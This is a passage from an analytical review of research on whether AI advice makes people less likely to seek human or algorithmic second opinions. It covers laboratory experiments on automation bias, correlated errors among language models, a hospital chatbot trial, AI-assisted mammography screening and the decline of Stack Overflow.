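Participants with access to the AI answered more questions but gave fewer correct answers in total, so some of them must have replaced a right answer with the AI's wrong one. They were also far more confident. In the second experiment, average confidence without payment was 76 out of 100 for people with AI and 30 for people without it.

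Paid participants were better off declining to answer if they thought their answer was less than 50% likely to be right. The figures for the third experiment imply that paid participants without AI lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions, while those with AI lost about 36 cents. Payment made people with AI more careful. They requested its answer for an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without payment, and got more answers right. But they still declined to answer much less often than people without AI.

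Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was usually wrong. This seems too strong, since participants did not know the AI was unusually unreliable and might reasonably have expected a modern chatbot to know the colour of a turtle. The researchers acknowledge that people might respond differently to an AI that is usually right. With such an AI, however, following its advice instead of answering "I don't know" would often be the correct decision.

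The experiments also included no human adviser. A friend who confidently remembered a red turtle might have reduced "I don't know" responses just as much, in which case the effect would come from having an answer and have little to do with algorithms. But AI supplies answers more easily than a friend does. Few friends are available at all hours or have an opinion on every film, and search engines now show AI summaries to people who never asked for them. The fourth experiment suggests that unrequested answers reduce "I don't know" responses about as much as requested ones do.

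The experiments do not show that people who no longer notice their ignorance ask others less often, though this is plausible. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants consulted anything besides the AI. People might even ask more often, because checking a doubtful answer with a friend ("Wasn't the turtle red?") may be easier than admitting they have no idea.

### How human advisers respond

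Human advisers may resent clients who also consult AI. Gerri Spassova of Monash University and Mauricio Palmeira of the University of South Florida studied this in four experiments, each with roughly 180 to 300 adults, according to PsyPost's *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships*. Advisers were less motivated to work with clients who had consulted AI. Monash University's *Revealed*, a summary of the research, attributes this to advisers feeling offended at being equated with a machine. It adds that clients who consult AI may seem less competent and less warm.

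Earlier studies found that advisers sometimes react badly when a client consults several human experts, taking it as a sign of distrust. Newer experiments, reported in InvestmentNews' *Advisors risk damaging trust when clients turn to AI for validation* (2026), compared clients who got a second opinion from an AI with clients who got one from another human expert. Advisers were consistently less willing to work with the clients who had used AI.

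The effect persisted when clients had used AI only for initial or complementary information. Packin's claim concerns this situation, where someone gets algorithmic advice before approaching a person. Clients who expect an adviser to be unwelcoming have a reason not to ask, besides the usual embarrassment of needing help, and those who don't expect it may get less effort from the adviser. These consequences are conjectures, because the experiments examined advisers' attitudes, not what clients did or how good the advice was.

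A client can avoid the problem by not mentioning the AI, which also helps to keep the adviser's opinion independent. By contrast, the workers in Chow and colleagues' vignettes were more willing to approach coworkers who could already see their AI conversations. Both findings may be right, because coworkers, unlike advisers, do not usually earn their living by selling the kind of advice the AI gave. But Chow and colleagues asked only the people seeking help, and the coworkers might have reacted less favorably than those people expected.

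### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives people advice from either an algorithm or a human, offers them a real human second opinion at a cost, and compares how many take it. That would be the most direct test of Packin's claim.

In such an experiment, researchers could give investors the same recommendation but tell half that it came from a robo-adviser and half that it came from a human adviser. Each investor could then spend $5 of their own earnings on a second opinion from a human adviser. If 20% of the robo-adviser group and 35% of the human-adviser group bought one, the algorithmic label would have reduced demand for second opinions.

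Investors who believed the robo-adviser was more accurate would have good reason to buy fewer reviews, so that result alone would not show that they had made a mistake. The researchers could control for this by showing both groups the same record of past accuracy. Beliefs about accuracy would explain the gap if it then disappeared. If it remained, something else must be discouraging people from asking, such as the feeling that they have already had enough help. Also offering a review by a second algorithm would show whether the investors had stopped checking altogether or had only stopped asking people.

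People who value human advice highly might instead be more willing to pay for it after hearing from a robo-adviser than after hearing from another human. MIT Sloan describes experiments by So, Sussman and Yang in which most people preferred a human adviser to an equally competent AI, and would pay more for one, unless their problem was embarrassing. But those participants were choosing a first adviser rather than a second.

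## Experiments that supply a second opinion, from a person or a machine

Asking for second opinions more often would help people only if they used them well. Several experiments give participants another opinion alongside a machine's advice and measure whether they still follow the machine when it is wrong. They usually do so less often, but they also tend to follow the machine less when it is right.

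### A stranger's view of twenty film reviews

The most direct evidence comes from three preregistered experiments in *Does More Advice Help?*, by Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin. American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with an AI model's answer on the screen. The model's answer was correct for 15 reviews and wrong for the other five.

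Lu and colleagues first had 34 other workers judge the reviews without seeing the model's answers. They picked the three who agreed with the model most often, the three who agreed least often, and three who agreed about half the time. In the first experiment, 428 participants saw the model's answer either alone or with the judgement of a peer from one of these groups.

Peers who mostly agreed with the model reduced overreliance by 12.0 percentage points but raised underreliance by 6.1. The model was right on 15 of the 20 reviews, so the average participant avoided about 0.6 errors (5 × 0.120) and made about 0.9 new ones (15 × 0.061). Accuracy did not change significantly. At these rates, the second opinions would have improved accuracy only if the model had been right less than about 66% of the time.

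Part of the trouble is that the peers were poor judges. Their accuracy, and the value of their disagreement as a warning, can be worked out from how often they agreed with the model:

| Peers | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Peers' own accuracy | Chance that the model was wrong, given that the peer disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 82% | 60% | 72% | 43% |
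| Medium agreement | 51% | 47% | 52% | 27% |
| Low agreement | 31% | 27% | 42% | 26% |

The model was wrong on 25% of the reviews, and disagreement from a medium- or low-agreement peer was almost no evidence that it was wrong on a particular one. Participants still gave that disagreement weight. The researchers' regression implies that a typical participant followed the model's wrong answers 79% of the time with no second opinion, 55% of the time when a high-agreement peer disagreed, and 49% of the time when a low-agreement peer did. For right answers, the figures were 87%, 67% and 73%.

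Participants could have told good peers from bad ones only by reading the reviews, and few can have read them properly. Each review was 280 to 300 words long, about 5,800 words in total, yet the median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds. Reading every review in that time would mean reading nearly 2,000 words a minute. Many must have skimmed and then counted votes. Someone deciding what to do with her savings would presumably consider the question more carefully, and might get more out of a second opinion than these workers did.

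In the second experiment, 516 participants saw second opinions from the same pool of human judgements, but some participants read that the opinions came from another AI model. The label made no significant difference to how far they relied on the first model. This counts against the idea that a person's view will hardly affect someone who has an AI's answer. It also suggests that people would listen to a second algorithm, as Packin hopes, though the opinions labelled as AI were human judgements and contained human mistakes. In two of the four groups with second opinions, participants were significantly less accurate than those without any.

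In the third experiment, second opinions were optional, and participants with access to them could see one by just clicking a button. Only 34.0% of those with high-agreement peers and 38.8% of those with low-agreement peers did so at least once in 20 reviews. Overall, participants requested a second opinion on about 15% of the reviews. They asked slightly more often when the model was wrong, but the difference was only marginally significant, so they had at best a weak sense of which cases were hard.

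Among everyone who had the button, underreliance rose and overreliance did not fall significantly. The results look better for the 31 people who consulted high-agreement peers at least once. Lu and colleagues matched them with people who had no button but were similar in age, education and other characteristics. The 31 followed 47% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 61% for their matches, without a significant rise in underreliance. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for their matches, but this difference could be due to chance. The comparison is also small and exploratory. People who press a button for another opinion may already be more inclined to doubt the first one, and matching on age and education cannot remove this problem because nobody knows which people in the control group would have pressed it.

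The low rate of asking is not clear evidence of Packin's "death of the second opinion", because no participant had a human first adviser for comparison and asking these peers would have helped little.

### Two people watching the same machine

A second person can also work alongside the first, as a co-pilot does. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether crews of two show less automation bias than individuals. Skitka's report for NASA appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Forty-eight pairs of students and 48 students working alone flew simulated flights with a monitoring aid. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. All the students knew that it could err and that the gauges and the map were always right. In each pair, one student steered and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the instruments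 and worked through multiplication problems.

The two-person crews did no better than individuals. Both groups missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two people had missed events at that rate independently, a crew would have missed only about 0.6 of the six. Given its size, the study would probably have detected a gain that large, but it cannot rule out a small one.

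One explanation is that both students relied on the same aid. If each waits for the machine to flag a problem, both will miss a problem it fails to flag, so the fact that neither has noticed one doesn't mean there isn't one. Another explanation is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into a task done alone.

A later experiment, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), helps to separate these explanations. People cross-checked an automated system alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's results to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone. Even the partners' combined results were no better than one person's. But when people with a partner expected individual feedback, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were better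 than one person's. Both kinds of pair used the same automation, so a shared cue cannot fully explain the difference. People also checked less when nobody would know who had failed to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly lists accountability, the task and the interface among the factors that seem to affect the strength of automation bias.

This is relevant to offices as well as cockpits. If two loan officers approve the same software recommendation, each assuming that the other has looked at the applicant's file, the bank may have no second opinion even though two people signed.

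### Advice from several AIs

Packin proposed that rival algorithms could supply the second opinion instead. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from one, three or five AIs. In the main study, each of 260 Japanese-speaking online workers made 50 predictions on one of three subjects: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to meet a partner again. They answered, read the advice and answered again. The AIs were decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of tests, and each was right 70% of the time. A language model, GPT-4o, explained in words how the trees reached their predictions.

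Participants predicted income and dating more accurately with advice from three AIs than with advice from one (73.7% correct against 70.6% for income, and a median of 68% against 64% for dating). The number of AIs made no significant difference for reoffending, and advice from five AIs was not significantly better than advice from one on any subject. When the five split three to two, reading their advice did not make participants more accurate.

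The trials with three AIs show how much unanimity matters. The table covers cases in which participants had first disagreed with the majority of the AIs:

| Prediction | Kept a right answer when two of three AIs were wrong | Kept a right answer when all three were wrong | Switched to the right answer when two of three AIs were right | Switched when all three were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60% | 21% | 46% | 90% |
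| Reoffending | 75% | 42% | 31% | 54% |
| Dating | 65% | 32% | 37% | 59% |

When a single AI disagreed with the rest of the panel, people were much better at resisting a wrong majority but much worse at accepting a right one. The film reviews showed the same trade-off. Deferring to a unanimous panel was often sensible, because unanimous panels were more accurate than the participants. But all the decision trees were trained on the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Participants also grew more confident after unanimous advice.

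Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that participants were partly counting votes and partly conforming. Several participants wrote that they had felt they had to go along with a majority of AIs. In a follow-up with 88 more people, giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy or reliance.

### How often models share a mistake

Most people who want a second algorithm will turn to another chatbot, not a decision tree. Whether it can correct the first chatbot depends on how often both are wrong about the same questions, and how often they then give the same wrong answer. If the second chatbot is wrong about half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer to 80% of those, it will confirm 40% of the first chatbot's errors.

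*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two in one measure. Among pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong, it calculates the share in which both are wrong in the same way. It then compares that share with the one expected from the two models' error rates and from how often other models agree on a wrong answer. This separates errors that two models share because they are unusually alike from errors they share because the question has a tempting wrong answer. The distinction hardly matters to a user, because either kind of shared error will look like confirmation.

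*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an extreme example of two models making the same mistakes. In one set of tests, a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. There is no publicly stated connection between the two models.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with several of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All of them got the same six questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to give it confidently, so hesitation would not have alerted a user to the error. With so few questions, the results are only suggestive. Newer models make fewer errors, but errors overlap more among accurate models, so the remaining ones may be harder for another model to catch.

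*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes many of the models' shared errors to attractive wrong options. It argues that reliability will have to come from better models or from tying answers to source documents, not from agreement among models. Someone with a legal question would probably do better to read the statute a chatbot cites than to ask a second chatbot.

### An AI that contradicts the doctor

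A machine can also give the second opinion on a human expert's advice. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes an experiment in which 135 American adults had an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which agreed or disagreed with the recommendation.

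When Dr. Alex agreed with the doctor, patients found the doctor's recommendation more credible. Disagreement made them less certain about the medical advice and more inclined to think the doctor lazy. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex humanlike. Disagreement raised uncertainty especially among people who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans, which fits Packin's theory. The experiment measured impressions of the doctor, not whether patients followed the advice. It also had no human second doctor, whose disagreement might have been just as unsettling.

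If patients think less of a doctor whose AI disagrees, doctors have a reason not to consult an AI in front of them. Cheng Chen, the study's first author, suggests that doctors could convey the disagreement indirectly, for instance by saying that one of their tools has highlighted points worth exploring. This might protect the patient's trust, but a patient who does not realise that the two opinions conflict cannot decide whether to get a third. It seems better for the doctor to point out the disagreement and explain why it may have arisen, as her co-author S. Shyam Sundar suggests. For example, the doctor could explain that the AI's data came mostly from white Western patients and that this patient is not one.

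### Packin's remedies

Packin wants algorithmic services to prompt their users to consult other sources. A "second opinion warning" would explain that other algorithms use different data, or process the same data differently. She would tailor the prompts using hypernudges, the legal scholar Karen Yeung's term for nudges that software continually adjusts based on data about each user. Someone who accepts every recommendation would get more prompts than a sceptic. Software could also search for alternatives and compare them for the user.

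Skitka's crew experiment included a simple prompt of this kind. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, and they made as many errors as the rest. Telling people in training that they must verify the instructions did not help significantly either. Participants whose training explained how people go wrong with automated aids followed fewer of the six wrong instructions, 2.59 on average compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. These students were checking gauges in a hurry, not choosing investments, but the result is a reason not to expect much from a standard notice at the bottom of a robo-adviser's page.

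The film-review experiments also suggest that showing everyone a second opinion on every decision would be a mistake, because people who always saw one rejected more good advice. Lu and colleagues suggest showing one when the AI itself is unsure. Packin's hypernudges would instead target credulous users, and a good system might do both. Someone would have to make firms run it honestly, since a company that sells advice has little reason to send its clients to a competitor. Hypernudges also work partly by steering people without their noticing, which is awkward in a proposal meant to protect free choice.

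Her other main remedy is the algorithmic audit, in which outsiders examine a company's system without exposing its trade secrets. Companies could offer bounties to anyone who finds a fault. She gives the example of Amazon, which learned that its recruiting algorithm discriminated against women only after testing it with other software. An audit protects users who would never have asked for a second opinion. It could also measure how often two services make the same errors, which no client can find out alone. But auditors look for patterns across many cases, so they would not notice that one investor needs her money next spring to buy a house.

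### Human reviewers in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Packin compares the reviewer to a juror who has heard inadmissible evidence. The comparison may extend to trained reviewers, since she cites research in which judges also struggled to disregard information they should not have seen.

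Experiments on inspection partly support her view. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others checked boards that a robot had apparently already marked. The robot was reliable until the last part of the experiment, when it missed five defects. Students checking after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

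The students who checked boards after the robot still uncovered almost all of each board, took their time and rated their effort as high. Cymek and colleagues infer that they searched less attentively. Lack of practice may also have contributed, because the robot had been finding the defects for them until then. Similarly, a record showing that a reviewer opened a file and spent ten minutes on it would not prove that she had thought about the case afresh.

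Reviewers who know the first answer can still help. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), pairs of people searched images for rare targets one after the other, a task modelled on the double reading of mammograms. Second inspectors who could not see the first inspector's marks showed no sign of loafing. Those who could see them spent less time searching, but they found as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. In both versions, pairs found more targets than people working alone. A reviewer who knows the algorithm's answer may therefore be reasonably good at clearing a customer it wrongly flagged for fraud, but worse at noticing fraud it missed.

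The person's right to express her point of view may matter more than the reviewer's independence, because she can supply facts the algorithm never had. A company could also have the reviewer decide the case before seeing the algorithm's result, though a reviewer who receives a complaint can guess that the result went against the person complaining.

The EU's AI Act requires a second reviewer only for high-risk remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The rule was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for this class of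 systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

Separate checks should stop the second person from copying the first, and recording each person's verdict by name should discourage loafing. But the rule does not require hiding the machine's match from the checkers, so both may start from the same suggestion, as Skitka's crews did. A stricter procedure would show each checker the machine's candidate among several similar faces, without revealing which one it picked. If both then chose that candidate, their agreement would be much stronger evidence that the match was right.

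## Field evidence from hospitals, banks, workplaces and question-and-answer sites

Field studies can show what happens to a human expert's opinion after an algorithm has produced a recommendation, because patients and bank customers usually have an expert in front of them. They also have much more to lose than most participants in laboratory experiments, who have nobody else to ask.

### A chatbot before the doctor

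The strongest study of this kind is *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. For a month in the summer of 2025, patients who booked online with any of 117 doctors had an even chance of receiving a link to a medical chatbot. They booked about a day ahead on average, and the link expired after the visit. The main comparison covers 11,666 completed visits, 5,828 by patients who received the link and 5,838 by patients who did not.

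| Outcome | Share of all visits | Change when patients got the link (percentage points) | Implied change among patients who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor prescribed any medicine | 87% | −4.6 | −27 |
| Doctor prescribed traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 | −13 |
| Doctor prescribed antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 | −9 |
| Doctor ordered a diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +16 |

The last column is much larger because patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had the link. If the link made no difference to those who ignored it, the whole fall of 4.6 points came from that 17.1%, which implies a fall of about 27 points among them (4.6 / 0.171). This figure applies only to people who chose to use the chatbot, who were younger and more often male and employed than the rest. The effect is large for such short conversations, at least three-quarters of which consisted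 of one message and one reply.

The changes went in the direction of the chatbot's advice. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics. Patients seldom raised these subjects themselves. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of lawsuits, because a bad drug recommendation could make a developer liable while an unnecessary test costs it nothing. Warning people off antibiotics is also good medical practice, so liability may not be the whole explanation. Using another chatbot would not have corrected the bias towards testing. The researchers put the patients' opening messages to six widely used models, and all six recommended tests without caution in at least 92% of mentions.

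Every patient in the comparison still saw a doctor, so the experiment shows a machine's opinion changing a human one rather than replacing it. The doctor's opinion was not independent either, since 80.6% of the chatbot users who answered a survey said they had told the doctor about it. Among doctors who considered patients' own medical knowledge very helpful, the link cut prescriptions by about 10 percentage points and raised testing by about 9. Among the other doctors, the figures were 3.5 and less than 1. Chen and colleagues describe the effects as largely absent among doctors who insist that patients follow their recommendations, but their estimates imply that those doctors' prescribing still fell by about 3 points.

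It is unclear whether the doctors were right to change what they prescribed. They may have learned something from patients who described their symptoms better, or they may have given in to requests. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe antibiotics, but the records do not show which patients needed the prescriptions they did not receive.

The link did not keep people away from doctors. Patients who received it missed their appointments no more often than the others, and between October and December they were about as likely to visit the hospital again. They were 1.2 points less likely to return within two weeks, but that estimate is only marginally significant. All of them had already booked when the link arrived, so the experiment did not cover people who consult a chatbot and never book, a group that only surveys have tried to count. Court records may come closer to showing AI replacing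 human advisers. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Shah and Levy, who found that generative AI has substantially increased the number of people representing themselves in US federal civil courts. Some of these people could never have afforded a lawyer, so AI did not replace one for them.

In the survey, 84.5% of patients with the link intended to comply fully with the doctor's advice, compared with about 90% of the others. They were also slightly less satisfied, with 83.3% very satisfied compared with about 86%, though this gap could be due to chance. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and those with the link were less likely to answer. The hospital's records, which cover all patients, show no difference in how often patients bought the medicines or completed the tests that doctors had ordered.

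If the fall in intended compliance is real, it could mean that patients considered the chatbot the better expert, as Packin would expect. It could equally mean that people who get two opinions defer less to either. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that gives the second explanation some support, in which patients with a medical professional in the family also followed medical guidance less closely. To tell the two explanations apart, the hospital would have had to offer a third group a conversation with another doctor before the visit.

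Patients can find a chatbot helpful and still be less satisfied with the consultation that follows. In the Sichuan survey, 84% of users rated the chatbot very helpful, yet patients with the link were less likely than those without it to say that communication with the doctor had gone very smoothly. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a study that Google's health app offered to 5,960 American adults, people who used a chatbot designed to prepare them for an appointment more often felt ready for it than people who used an ordinary chatbot. But they answered immediately after the chatbot conversation, so their answers don't show how satisfied they were with the appointment itself.

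### A banker's name on the software's advice

In the Sichuan hospital the client consulted the software, whereas in a German savings bank the expert did. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, trained a model on more than a million past personal loans to predict which borrowers would default. They then asked 27 of the bank's advisers to assess loans, first alone and then with the model's risk rating on the screen. The advisers had the final say, and their final recommendations agreed with the model's 70% of the time and were about as accurate.

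In the autumn of 2021, research assistants approached customers at two of the bank's branches, and 130 of them provided usable answers. Customers had 100 euros to invest or keep for each of ten loans, and made each decision before receiving advice and again afterward. A lottery determined who would be paid the real outcome of one decision. Some customers learned that an AI had produced the advice, and others learned that a banker had produced it with an AI. The rest received the same banker-and-AI advice but were told only about the banker.

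For four of the loans, the AI's advice and the joint advice were identical. Customers followed it 79% of the time when they knew a banker had taken part and 68% when they believed it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the banker's involvement increased how often customers followed the advice by 15.5 percentage points. Mentioning the AI alongside the banker made no significant difference.

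This result counts against Packin's premise in the field where she expected it to hold best. Her online respondents had more confidence in an automated adviser than in a stockbroker, but these customers, who had real money at stake, were more willing to follow advice that a human had approved. Both results may be right. An adviser at one's own savings bank differs from a stockbroker one has never met, and people who still visit a branch probably like dealing with bankers more than most people do.

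The customers' preference had little to do with the quality of the advice. In a follow-up online experiment, Yang and colleagues found that the banker's involvement worked mainly through emotional trust, not through a belief that banker and software together would be more accurate. The bankers had in fact made no detectable difference to accuracy. At the bank, their involvement had a stronger effect on customers when the loans were riskier.

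Attaching a person's name to an algorithm's advice can therefore make it more persuasive without making it more informative. In this experiment customers earned more by following the advice, which was correct on seven of the ten loans. With a worse model, the banker's name would have made them more likely to follow bad advice. A customer might also think she had heard two opinions, when the banker had seen the model's rating before forming hers. The experiment gave customers no way to seek another adviser, so it could not show whether they would have done so.

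### Breast screening with one radiologist instead of two

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested what happens when a breast screening programme removes a second human opinion. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish programme. In the trial, software first gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on higher-scoring images.

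Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this system or to the usual two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers, which screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

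| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists found 76 more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and raised only seven more false alarms. This is the best evidence that decisions don't necessarily get worse with fewer human opinions.

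The difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), so the result is less impressive than the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial aimed to show that the new system was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did. The true rate of interval cancers could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than with two radiologists.

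The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, presumably because most of the corresponding cancers in the other group had not yet caused symptoms. Later screening would find some of them, and others might never have made the woman ill. Such cancers still count in favour of the AI system's sensitivity. Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Finding invasive cancers while they are small probably helps many women, but the trial measured the accuracy of screening, not deaths.

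The system resembles asking for a second opinion only on hard cases. Software read every image, and a second radiologist read only those it scored as most likely to show cancer. The trial cannot separate the effect of this sorting from the effect of the marks on the images. Some cancers may even have been missed because only one radiologist read the low-scoring images, and the marks may have helped radiologists find a larger number of additional cancers in other images.

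The health service chose which opinions to drop, tested the choice on a large scale and kept at least one radiologist on every case, so these results don't justify a patient skipping a second opinion because she trusts a chatbot. Jessie Gommers, quoted in AJMC, says the results could justify using AI to reduce radiologists' workload. An earlier study in Stockholm replaced one of the two radiologists with AI for independent reading. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, the AI and one radiologist performed as well as two radiologists and produced fewer false positives.

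The radiologist who remains is a weak safeguard if the software's opinion sways her. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale for mammogram findings, after seeing a rating that they believed came from a new AI system but that the researchers had prepared. The first ten prepared ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

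| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls overstate the harm because the baseline is accuracy with correct advice, not accuracy without advice. Correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column above what the radiologists would have managed alone. Still, it is hard to believe that inexperienced radiologists working unaided would have got four out of five of the images with incorrect suggestions wrong.

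The experiment and the Swedish trial are compatible, because the overall effect of such software depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose very experienced radiologists would rate 75% of images correctly on their own. Using the figures in the table, software that is wrong on 30% of images, as the simulated system was, would lower their accuracy to about 71%. Software that is wrong on 5% would raise it to about 80%, even though the radiologists would be just as easy to mislead, because it would seldom give them wrong advice. In either case, patients whose images the software misjudged would be more likely to get a wrong reading than if the radiologists had worked alone.

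AI advice can also make a radiologist more confident without making her re-examine the image. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons trainee radiologists gave for revising their assessments after seeing an AI's output. They changed ratings sometimes because they noticed something they had overlooked and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A trainee who becomes more confident for that reason has less cause to consult a colleague, even though she has seen nothing new in the image.

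### Programmers who stopped asking strangers

Most of the evidence on whether office workers ask their colleagues less often is still based on what they say they would do, as in the vignettes of Chow and colleagues. There is a better record for programmers, who post questions on the public website Stack Overflow for other users to answer, comment on and vote on. Activity there fell sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

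In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated that posting on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared it with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. A general loss of interest in forums should have reduced posting on those sites too. Some users of the comparison sites did use ChatGPT, so the true effect may be larger. Users' ratings of posts did not change significantly, which suggests that people were taking more than trivial questions to ChatGPT.

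Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen compared Stack Overflow with Reddit's programming communities in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024). The number of questions on Stack Overflow fell most for subjects that ChatGPT handled well, while the Reddit communities showed no decline. Burtch and colleagues suggest that social ties protected the Reddit communities. If so, chatbots more readily replace people we ask only for answers than people whose company we also enjoy.

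ChatGPT is probably the main cause of Stack Overflow's decline, given the timing and the subjects affected, but other factors contributed. Activity was already falling before ChatGPT appeared. With millions of questions already answered, users also have fewer new ones to ask, and the site's moderators are known for closing duplicates. Comparisons with other sites can rule out causes that affect all forums, but not a cause specific to Stack Overflow that happened to grow stronger around the time ChatGPT launched. Burtch and colleagues found the decline concentrated among newer users, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among experienced and inexperienced users.

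It is unclear how much of this was a loss of second opinions. Someone who posts a question usually has no answer yet, so ChatGPT mostly replaced a first opinion. But an answer on Stack Overflow often appears alongside rival answers, comments and votes, which a chatbot's answer lacks. Programmers can run the code to see whether it works, so they may ask fewer people without checking less.

### Students whose friends ask ChatGPT for them

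Hou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities between June and October 2024. Thirteen of them said that students still asked each other for help, but that the help now often came from AI. This change would not show up in counts of questions. One woman who never used ChatGPT said that her friends sent her its code whenever she asked for a hint. Another admitted to pasting a friend's question into ChatGPT and sending back the answer, and said the friend thanked her warmly. Others who asked for help were told to ask ChatGPT themselves.

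If a student consults ChatGPT and then asks a friend who passes on ChatGPT's answer, the student will hear the same opinion twice, but a survey would count the friend's answer as a second opinion.

The students' reasons for asking each other less do not sound much like deference to an expert. One said he found it more comforting to ask a friend, but that asking was no longer worth the trouble once ChatGPT had solved the problem. Another thought his classmates now asked each other less, but he still compared solutions with his friends because people's programming styles differ, as their handwriting does. He wanted an independent opinion and knew the chatbot could not give him one.

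Hou and colleagues describe these reports as anecdotal, and the interviewers had asked directly how AI was affecting the students' social lives, which invites people to find an effect. Some of the changes have other possible causes. A fourth-year student said that each class used to have a busy Discord chat group, but that these had since gone quiet. Students in their fourth year in 2024 had typically started in 2020, when the pandemic kept many classes online and chat groups were one of the few ways to meet classmates. They had also moved from introductory courses full of beginners with questions to smaller advanced ones. The groups might well have gone quieter without ChatGPT, though that would not explain why friends were passing on its answers.

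## Surveys of what people say they do

Interviews and hospital records don't show how many people take an algorithm's advice without asking anyone else. Opinion surveys cover far more people, and the best ones are about health in the United States, where far fewer adults still get health information from chatbots than from health care providers. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about 20% of adults said they got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with about 85% for health care providers.

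### People who ask a chatbot and do not see a doctor

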